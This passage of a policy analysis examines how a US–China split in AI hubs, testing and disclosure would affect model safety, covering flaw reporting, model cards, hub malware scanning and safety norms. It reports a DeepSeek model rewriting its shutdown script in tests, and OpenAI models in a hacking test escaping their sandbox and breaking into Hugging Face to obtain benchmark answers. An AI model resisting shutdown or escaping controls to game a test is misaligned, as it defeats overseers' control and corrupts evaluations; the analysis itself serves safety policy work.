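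DeepSeek also hired Concordia AI to test a single model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. 范's *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (2026) reports that, in tests of whether the model would let someone shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them. The model often seemed to notice that it was being tested, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use.

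A month earlier, a Chinese safety group had found a similar problem. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. The similar findings make it less likely that Concordia's result came from a quirk of its test.

Concordia, a Beijing group, could still test at least one American hosted model five months after the June export controls on Anthropic. Its November assessment used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol for comparison, along with an older DeepSeek model and two Chinese models from other companies. It did not include GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model on which UK AISI had published results in September. Concordia may have lacked access, or it may have chosen its models before September.

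Chinese testers would find it hard to get around a complete cut-off from American models. Chinese companies have reached these models through proxy networks and false accounts, but an institute that publishes its methods can hardly do the same. Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory could still test Chinese models, and Americans could still read the results, but Chinese testers would have to rely on American companies' own reports about their best models.

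### Reporting a flaw and fixing the copies

When testers find a flaw in a foreign model, they need to send the developer the exact model version, the prompts and the settings. They should also report how often the flaw occurs, since a model may give a dangerous answer only three times in ten. The developer then tries to reproduce the flaw and decides how to fix it. In a post that UK AISI published in September 2025, the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software disclosure practices can carry over to AI safeguards.

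The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw by changing a filter or retraining the model, and every user gets the correction with their next request. For example, The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each jailbreak worked on many kinds of request. Both companies can patch their models.

An open-weight developer can correct its own service just as fast, but a new filter there doesn't protect copies run elsewhere. In Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek's model, attacks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and DeepSeek's filters restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points. Anyone who runs the weights without adding filters gets none of that protection.

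The developer can fix the model itself only by publishing new weights, and each person who holds a copy then has to replace it. Suppose Alibaba corrected a flaw in Qwen3.6-27B. AI Singapore would have to repeat its regional training on the new weights, the user who compressed the result would have to compress it again, and FriendliAI's customers would have to switch to the new file. If any of them didn't, the flaw would stay in every copy further along the chain. Qwen's team published only about 0.2% of the GGUF conversions of its models, so replacing its own files would leave nearly all the conversions uncorrected.

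This makes it harder to decide when to publish a flaw. Someone who finds a software flaw usually waits for a fix before publishing, because most users will install it. Waiting protects fewer people if most copies of a model will never be updated. Secrecy also does little against a criminal who has the weights, because they can train the model further to remove its refusals and don't need a jailbreak.

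Keeping a model's flaw secret mainly protects businesses that let the public talk to the model, such as Airbnb, whose assistant uses Qwen. Someone who finds a flaw could privately warn the largest of these businesses before publishing it, but many companies don't disclose which model they use.

A split would make it harder to report a model's flaws privately to its developer. An American who found a flaw in a Chinese model would have to consider the export rules on contact with blacklisted companies such as Z.ai, and might also worry that the developer would pass the report to the Chinese government, as Chinese law requires for software flaws.

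### Forty teams looking for one flaw

The number of testers can greatly affect whether a flaw is found. Suppose 40 teams around the world independently examine the same open-weight model, and each has a 5% chance of finding a certain dangerous flaw. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one team finds it is about 87%.

If the teams are divided into two groups of 20 that never share findings, each group has a 64% chance of finding the flaw. Both find it 41% of the time, neither does 13% of the time, and in the remaining 46% of cases only one group knows about it.

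The chance that somebody finds the flaw is still 87%, because everyone still has the weights. But if the developer listens only to teams on its own side, the chance that it hears about the flaw falls from 87% to 64%. In 23% of cases, foreign teams know about a flaw that the developer does not. If one side also lost access to the model, only 20 teams would be looking, and the chance that anybody finds the flaw would drop to 64%.

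Sharing half of each side's findings would recover part of the loss, giving each side a 76% chance of knowing about the flaw. Many findings already go unshared, so the 87% starting point is too high. If only half are shared now, a complete split would lower each side's chance by about 11 percentage points instead of 23.

Each country could also hire more testers, but without sharing, each would need 40 teams to get back to 87%. The world would then pay for 80 teams to do what 40 had done together.

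Real teams are not independent, and the effect of a split depends on how their work overlaps:

| Assumption | All 40 teams share | Each side alone | Only one side knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent teams, 5% each | 87% | 64% | 46% |
| Teams in groups of four with identical methods, so 40 teams count as 10 | 40% | 23% | 35% |
| Half of all flaws are beyond every team; each team has a 10% chance with the rest | 49% | 44% | 11% |
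| Only one country's teams can find the flaw, with a 10% chance each | 88% | 88% for that country, 0% for the other | 88% |

If every team uses the same few public jailbreaks, many of the 40 teams are repeating each other's work, and the number of teams overstates how thoroughly a model has been tested. If flaws are either fairly easy to find or impossible for any team to find, a split lowers each side's chance of finding a flaw by only about five percentage points, because 20 teams will catch most of the easy ones.

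A split would weaken testing most where the two countries' testers are good at different things. In one small example, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A foreign team that tested only in English would have missed most of this, and a Chinese team that noticed it might not have felt free to publish it.

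## What model documentation and hub rules reveal about safety

Even testers who have a model's weights depend on documentation to learn what data the developer used and which tests it ran. They get most of that documentation from the hub that hosts the model. A national split would spread it across hubs with different rules. The harm would depend partly on how well developers have documented their models while sharing a hub.

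### What a safety reviewer needs

| Fact | Who can supply it | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Rarely possible |
| Base model | Developer; sometimes users who recognise it, as with Cursor and Kimi | Compare the weights, if both models are available |
| Changes made to the base model | Whoever made the derivative | Compare the two models' weights and behaviour |
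| Tests run | Developer; outside testers for their own tests | Repeat the published ones |
| Known failures | Developer; users who report problems | Try to reproduce them |
| Licence | Developer, through the hub's page | Compare it with the base model's licence |
| Contact for reporting flaws | Developer | Write to it |
| Upload dates, file versions, malware scans | Hub | Compute the file's hash, scan it again |

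Most of these facts have to come from the developer. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for people who upload models, recommends that a card describe the model's intended uses, limits, training, datasets and test results. The guide doesn't ask for a contact for reporting flaws. Developers can also fill in standard fields, such as the licence and the base model, which the hub uses to link related pages. Hugging Face adds some facts itself, including the upload date and number of downloads. With these records, researchers can follow a trait such as a licence through several generations of derivatives, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025).

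Many developers ignore the recommendations. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found that developers disclosed the training datasets for 14% of the models, reported something about bias for 18% and specified a licence for 32%. It also cites a study that found Hugging Face had the poorest documentation of the major platforms.

These gaps would limit the AI "bill of materials" that the House chairmen want. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a program that builds such lists from Hugging Face's records and leaves missing fields empty to measure the gaps. A company that generated its list in the same way from a blank model card would learn little about the model it was running.

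### Disclosure fell while developers shared a hub

The best evidence on how documentation has changed comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, and they used its internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

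Hugging Face's metadata fields often leave out training data, so four annotators read the model cards and papers for a sample of models. The sample combined the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks, for a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. The disclosure figures come from this sample, so they describe popular models and not the whole hub.

The records show a large shift between countries. Before late 2022, American developers had more than 60% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Most of the rest went to individuals and to online or international groups. (Hugging Face's figure of 41% for China, from its March 2026 report, covers a later period and may use a different method.)

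Disclosure fell over the same years:

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data named and publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The rise of Chinese models can't explain most of the decline in training data disclosure. The share of downloads going to models with public training data had already dropped by 26 percentage points by 2024, before DeepSeek and Qwen took a large share of the market. It dropped another 14 points in 2025.

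Part of the decline may come from how the annotators classified derivatives. They looked only at data that the maker of a derivative had added, so if someone compressed a fully documented model without adding data, they recorded the result as "not disclosed". Quantized models grew from almost nothing to 12.2% of downloads. They could therefore account for at most about a third of the 33-point long-term rise in undisclosed data, but up to 8.4 of the 11.5 points added between 2024 and 2025. Other kinds of repackaging may have had a similar effect. The decline up to 2024 is therefore better established than the decline since then.

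A safety reviewer loses little when a compressed copy of a model has no data of its own, as long as its page links to a well-documented original that the reviewer can consult.

Even with this correction, the decline counts against the idea that a common hub secures transparency. Developers from most countries were uploading to the same site, with the same recommended card, and users could compare their pages side by side. Many developers still stopped disclosing their data, or users moved to models whose developers had never disclosed theirs. Longpre and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, that developers gain more from restricting access as models become larger and more valuable. That incentive would exist however many hubs there were.

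The figures don't show that a split would be harmless, because developers might have disclosed even less without a common hub. The common hub also made it possible to measure the decline. After a split, researchers repeating the study would need records from at least two companies and would have to reconcile their different ways of counting downloads.

### What reviewers got from DeepSeek

Peer review has sometimes led developers to disclose information they had not put on the hub. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that covered the model's training and its math and coding scores but included almost nothing about safety tests. The journal Nature published a revised version of the report in September 2025. Its editors wrote that some referees had asked about the missing safety tests, and that DeepSeek responded by adding a section on them.

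The new section was useful to people who run the weights themselves. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding its risk-control system raised the level. Someone who had downloaded R1 would have had the model without that system.

But the information came eight months after the release. By then R1 was the most downloaded of the models created in the year that Longpre and colleagues examined, with 2.8% of downloads. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek ran the tests for the referees or had run them earlier and not published them. One paper can't establish how often peer review would prompt disclosure, and few developers submit their models to a journal. Still, the case suggests that a split in research venues, like the Chinese boycott of NeurIPS, could reduce disclosure more than a split between hubs, since referees can insist on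 answers that a card template can't enforce.

### Rules on three hubs

The hubs differ more in security than in documentation. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five platforms as of October 2025. Three host large general collections: Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG (a Chinese hub with about 193,000 models).

| | Hugging Face | ModelScope | OpenCSG |
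|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Recommends uses, limits, training, datasets and results | Accepts a placeholder card | Recommends training data, results, risks and limits |
| Malware scanning | On every upload | None documented | None documented |
| Warnings about code in a model's files | On the model's page | Only after download | None documented |
| Base model | Standard field, with links to derivatives | Standard field | Not in the suggested template |

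The recommendations in OpenCSG's guide are close to Hugging Face's, and its template has a heading for risks and limitations. In Tessl's copy of ModelScope's developer documentation, the licence is optional for creating a model page. On paper, then, a developer who moved from Hugging Face to a Chinese hub would find fairly similar guidance on what a good model card contains.

Malware scanners check a model's files for harmful code, such as commands that might steal passwords. Some file formats can hide commands that run when a user opens the model. Other models are too new in design for standard software, so they come with extra code that also runs on the user's computer. About 37,000 models on Hugging Face and 3,200 on ModelScope include this extra code. Scanners don't test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so a clean scan is no evidence that the model behaves safely.

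Hugging Face's scans have gaps too. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of the scanners Hugging Face uses on the extra code. The scanners found nothing in the parts that run when a model is loaded, because they mainly inspect weight files. Other tools found weaknesses, but their results differed on which hubs had the most. One flagged 8% of the models with extra code on Hugging Face, 7% on ModelScope and 32% on OpenCSG, while another flagged 5%, 16% and 5%, respectively. Many of the findings were minor, and the results don't support a ranking of the hubs. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository reached Hugging Face's trending list before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*.

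Weak scanning is a problem on American hubs as well as Chinese ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared Hugging Face with four other hubs, including Google's TensorFlow Hub and the American PyTorch Hub, and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. If Chinese developers stopped using Hugging Face, their foreign users would lose its scans, even if the developers moved to PyTorch Hub.

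Hugging Face also lets developers gate a model, so that users must accept conditions or share their details before downloading it, as Meta does with its Llama models. Gated models accounted for 3.6% of 2025 downloads in the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined. A gate stops few determined people, but it can give the developer a list of users to email about a serious flaw. Most models on ModelScope can be downloaded directly, according to ModelScope's description of its software. If someone uploads a copy of a gated model there, the original developer cannot find out who downloads it.

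### One derivative on two hubs

The version history of nunchaku-tech's *Model Card for nunchaku-flux.1-kontext-dev* on ModelScope shows how documentation can go missing between hubs. Black Forest Labs, a German company, published the original image-editing model, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, on Hugging Face under a licence that forbids commercial use. The Nunchaku Team quantized it and put the compressed version on ModelScope.

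The first card named no base model and gave the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. The rest was ModelScope's standard text for contributors who have not provided a description. The team later uploaded a full card with the base model, the compression method, the correct licence and a notice crediting Black Forest Labs. The wrong licence was probably a default setting rather than the team's decision, since it appeared in an otherwise unfilled template.

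Another ModelScope model, by a user called MAILAND, has a card with the same template and Apache licence. Its stated base is FLUX.1-dev, which Black Forest Labs also licenses only for non-commercial use. The card names ModelScope's copy of FLUX.1-dev rather than the original on Hugging Face, so someone searching Hugging Face for derivatives of the original would not find this model.

Information about the Nunchaku model could disappear at several points:

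1. **Compression.** The full card has no safety tests of the compressed version and no list of known failures.
2. **The first upload to ModelScope.** The model's origin was missing until the team replaced the card. Anyone who had already downloaded it had a file of unknown origin with the wrong licence.
3. **The link back.** The corrected card sends readers to Hugging Face for the original model and its licence. China blocks that site, so many of ModelScope's users can't open either page.
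4. **Further copies.** The history survives on a third server, which copies ModelScope's pages and had the corrected card by April 2026. A server that had made a single copy before the correction would still show the Apache licence.
5. **A new version of the original.** Hugging Face has a field in which a developer can name a model's successor, and it then shows a link on the old page. If Black Forest Labs used it to announce a safer version, the notice would appear on Hugging Face but not on the Nunchaku page on ModelScope.

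Even within a single hub, corrections to a base model may not reach its derivatives. Nothing on Hugging Face's own pages requires a derivative's author to adopt them, though the base-model field lets readers click through to the original and see the notice. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) describes this tracking as limited and proposes a single standard record for every model. Such a record could help across hubs if it identified models by something that stays the same everywhere, such as a file hash, rather than by their name on one site.

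Two cases can't show how common these losses are. A proper study would take several hundred models on both hubs, check that the files match, and compare the licence, base model, limitations and date of the last correction on each pair of pages. It would also have to record who made the second copy, because a developer who maintains both pages will probably keep them more alike than a stranger would.

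### Warnings that stay on the page

Even with a single hub, users often miss its warnings. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched other people's code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged. They found 22.1% of the models in at least one GitHub project. Across more than 5,000 projects, the code named a flagged model in over 21,000 places. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 applications.

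One of the models sorts text by sentiment and has more than 655,000 downloads. The scanner flagged its file format because files in that format can run hidden commands. The model still appears in 449 projects, and others have fine-tuned 24 models from it, some of which use the same format.

A flag doesn't mean an attack has happened, and some of these projects may never load the model. But the count of derivatives is probably too low, because it relies on developers declaring their base model. Nguyen and colleagues looked for common patterns in 1,156 of the program files and found no sign in any pattern that the programmers had checked where a model came from.

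Many users already don't read a model's warnings, because a program that loads the model fetches its files by name and nobody has to open the web page where the warnings appear. A split would therefore take away less than it seems to. The people who do read the warnings would lose the most, including safety testers and the engineers who choose models for large companies.

### One company decides what to remove

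The company that runs the main hub can take down a model for most of the world. In late 2023, Hugging Face removed several models that generated recordings of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder removed one of them, saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it and that the hub forbids impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden, then the American president, were still available.

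The removals came weeks after Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking it, which led to suspicion that the company was trying to please Beijing. The company may instead have acted on complaints about some models and received none about others, since it has too many uploads to review them all. In either case, users could not have predicted from the company's written rules which models it would remove.

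Hugging Face decides what to do with a model whose makers have stripped out its refusals. Testers may want to study such a model, and criminals may want to use it. If Hugging Face removes it, both have to look elsewhere. A second large hub abroad would make a mistaken removal less damaging because a copy may survive there, but copies of models that were rightly removed may survive too.

Developers on separate hubs would still be subject to this kind of decision, as users of the Chinese code host Gitee found in 2022. A tester would have two companies to appeal to, under two governments, and at least one of the companies would probably be hard to reach.

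### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A hub that many developers share is also a single target for attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied program packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to get them.

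Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder got in through the hub's automatic processing of uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in that process to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. From there, the attacker collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

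The models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Many research groups keep their benchmark questions and answers on that site, so an intruder who copied the answers to several benchmarks could make the scores on all of them doubtful.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. An attacker with similar access might have tried to replace a popular model's files or delete a warning from its card. Thousands of companies would then have downloaded the altered version from a source they trusted.

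An independent copy abroad would help to detect this. If a model's file on Hugging Face suddenly had a different hash from the file on ModelScope, and the developer had announced no update, something would be wrong. But this works only if the second hub keeps its older copy, because a mirror that updates automatically would fetch the altered file too. A second hub also gives attackers another target. Siddiq and colleagues list compromised mirrors among the ways an attacker could alter a model's code, and neither of the two Chinese hubs in their comparison documents any scanning of uploads.

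The public learned much about the attack because the companies involved chose to publish. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face then published a report of 23 printed pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points.

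Other hubs that process datasets automatically may have the same weaknesses. Engineers at ModelScope could read Hugging Face's disclosure and check their own systems, and an ordinary separation of hubs would not have stopped them. A private warning before the details became public, like the one OpenAI gave the maker of the package software, would have helped them more, but an exchange restriction could delay or prevent such a warning.

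## Whether separation lowers or raises safety norms

Developers and testers provide most model cards, outside tests and private warnings voluntarily, and few laws punish those who don't. If a split changed what developers expect of one another, it could do more harm than the loss of a model's page on a shared hub. Some people expect developers to become less careful when foreigners can no longer check their work. Others expect national regulators to do better than volunteers, and others think competition already determines how careful companies are.

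### How a norm gets from one developer to another

A developer can copy a practice after reading about it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let only organisations it trusted use Mythos. In August Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks of safety work and giving selected security partners early access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

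Z.ai could learn about Anthropic's approach from the news, without a shared hub or a conversation with Anthropic, which would have been legally awkward because Z.ai is on the Entity List. But it adopted a much weaker version. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their strongest hacking models for as long as they offer them, whereas Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3 after two weeks. Z.ai may instead have come up with the delay independently, or acted on advice from its government.

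Reputation works differently, because it depends on someone testing the model and the developer caring about the result. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. The new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, higher than K3 but lower than the 90.5% scored by a version trained without the precautions (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

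Moonshot did not credit the British and American test for its filtering, and it may have had other reasons. Z.ai had set an example in August, and China had published draft export controls on AI hacking tools eight days before the launch. The draft probably came too late to prompt the filtering, which has to happen before or during training, but the government had been discussing limits with Chinese AI companies since June.

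Customers can also spread a norm by refusing to buy models that haven't undergone certain tests. This works across borders only if developers on both sides can sell in the same market, so a ban on using foreign models would end it even if all the model files stayed on a shared hub. A country's laws mostly apply within its borders, but they can also reach foreign companies that sell there. American developers published fuller safety plans as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies.

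Publication rules are the only one of these routes that requires a shared place to publish. Hugging Face could require uploaders of popular models to list known failures, just as NeurIPS can reject papers that break its code of ethics. So far Hugging Face has mostly just recommended documentation, and developers have disclosed less over time. Separate hubs would therefore remove a possible way to enforce norms, though one that Hugging Face has hardly used.

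### What companies have promised and what Chinese law requires

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

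In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance announced commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent about their models and support research on advanced risks, but they did not promise to set thresholds.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Chinese rules for public AI services |
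|---|---|---|---|
| Who they cover | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | 17 Chinese companies | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| When a company must hold a model back | When it cannot keep severe risks below its own thresholds | Not specified | When the service fails its security assessment |
| Who enforces them | Nobody | Nobody | The internet regulator and other authorities |
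| Publishing weights | Covered as a form of deployment, with no separate rule | No risk level at which weights must stay private | Generally outside the rules |

The Chinese rules, in force since August 2023, are much more specific than either pledge. Under the February 2024 version of the supporting technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The list of risks starts with content that threatens state power or national unity. Most of the rest concerns discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, such as privacy.

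These rules expressly exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that only uploads weights is therefore generally exempt, but one that builds a public chatbot from those weights has to register it. Someone in Brazil who downloads the weights may get a model that was never put through the Chinese test. Webster similarly says that China's regulations are unusually well developed for AI services hosted in China, especially on censorship and monitoring.

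China is starting to regulate model weights through export law. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. The controls would apply to deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not to foreigners using a model through its developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign testers could lose access to the weights of some models but still use the hosted versions.

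Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The controls were still a draft, so some kind of government registration for releases was evidently already in use. The announcement also suggests that Beijing does not intend to stop open releases altogether, and Concordia AI titled its briefing on the draft "not the end of open weight".

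Chinese officials address the most severe risks mainly through guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the internet regulator did not rush to issue further binding rules after those on generative AI. It has relied instead on TC260, a standards committee that updates a national safety framework each year. The 2025 edition, which Sheehan and Singer analysed, covered loss of control, and a third edition followed in September 2026.

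The idea of a company safety framework has also spread to China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote one with Concordia AI, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. The laboratory needs access to hosted services to test American models, but for the framework both organisations could work from those that Western companies had already put online. Persuading Chinese developers to adopt such a framework took longer.

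### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tried to measure what developers do in practice. For its summer 2026 index, it collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

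| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Grade for current harms | Published safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | C- | No | Yes |
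| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- | No | No |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. That holds for the failing grades, but the four best companies are all American. American companies average 1.78 and Chinese ones 0.74, so grades do differ by country. But that gap of about one point is smaller than the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI, which are both American.

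The national gap nearly disappears on current harms. Converted to numbers, the letter grades average about 1.5 for the American companies and about 1.4 for the Chinese ones. This area includes four sets of outside benchmark results, so it depends less on what a company writes about itself. It also counts reported incidents and military work, which may lower American companies' grades more because they face more lawsuits and press coverage. The gap is widest in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F and reviewers found little or nothing from them to assess.

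The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. The survey makes this problem worse because the five companies that answered it are also the top five, which had a 1 in 126 probability of happening by chance. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their grades, since taking part is one of the indicators.

Open-weight developers also have reason to complain, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by further training, and nobody can reliably prevent that once the weights are published. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts and that its customers can add whatever controls they need. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an Axios article, notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic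 risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. These views may make all the grades harsher, but they are less likely to explain how the companies rank.

The index shows that signing the Seoul commitments achieved little at some companies. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, signatories Z.ai and Mistral had not published safety frameworks. xAI had published one, but reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The companies' practices differed even though they had signed the same document, used the same hub and sold to many of the same customers.

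### If foreigners can no longer check

Separation would weaken safety norms if foreign scrutiny makes developers more careful, a split reduces that scrutiny, and fear of a foreign rival makes companies less willing to show restraint.

DeepSeek added a section on safety tests to its R1 paper after referees at Nature asked for one, which is the best evidence that outside scrutiny can work. Moonshot's filtering is weaker evidence, since only the timing connects it to the foreign test. How much scrutiny a split would remove depends mainly on whether people in other countries can still get new weights.

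Chinese officials may also rely on information from abroad. Chinese experts have told Webster that Americans will probably run into new dangers first because American models are ahead. Officials may therefore believe they have time to block a risky release at home. This approach would work only if American companies publish what goes wrong. If they stopped, perhaps because they feared helping a rival, China would lose its early warning while its own models kept improving.

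The evidence on rivalry comes from companies' pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges. Some of the new wording depends on what competitors do. Under the resulting rule, one reviewer wrote, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

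A split could make that kind of condition easier to abuse. Suppose an American company promises to pause when its model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, unless a competitor's model has already passed that level. If the company and its critics can download the strongest Chinese model, they can test whether it has. If the weights stay in China and nobody outside can test them properly, the company can assume the Chinese model has passed that level and carry on.

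But the four companies weakened their pledges while Chinese weights were free to download, and the competitors they had in mind may have been one another. Governments also became suspicious without a split. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a conspiracy that would benefit only China (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Giving the two countries better access to each other's models would not resolve this disagreement.

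In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives a different reason to expect harm. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs, so organisations elsewhere depend on weights that others have trained. If governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects those organisations to turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers under weaker rules, where fewer people can see what they are doing.

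Gomes also argues that restricting downloads misses the main weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service to undo a closed model's safety training by training it further on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. However, OpenAI can check its customers' training examples or close their accounts, and nobody has that control over people who download a model.

The evidence that restrictions lead people to hide their activity is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but not that the bans increased the overall danger, since some people presumably obeyed them.

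Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips that can prove how people have used them. One of the first rules would make chips record every training run above a set amount of computing. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing than that, so the rule would miss it, a gap Gomes criticises in European law. Chips already in use would also run for years without the checks, and the scheme would need the United States and China to agree on who sets the rules, which a hostile split would make less likely.

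### If national regulators take over

The first argument for separation is that voluntary norms are weak. Nobody penalised Z.ai or Mistral for missing the Seoul deadline, but a Chinese company cannot legally offer a chatbot to the public if the chatbot fails its assessment. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. American officials showed similar power in June 2026, when they put export controls on Fable 5 and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards.

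Governments could also refuse entry to models that fail their tests. China's 2024 standard went some way towards this. Under it, companies building public services on someone else's model were to use one registered with the authorities, which on its face rules out unregistered foreign models. A developer that wanted to reach users of those services would have to pass the test. The American security case for excluding Chinese models could support a similar system, though DHS banned DeepSeek by name rather than setting a test it could pass.

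A government doesn't need a separate ecosystem to use most of these powers. China regulates its chatbots while Chinese developers publish on Hugging Face, and the June controls did not stop Anthropic's researchers from reading Chinese papers. Separation mainly adds the power to keep out foreign weights, which works on law-abiding companies but does little to stop criminals. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

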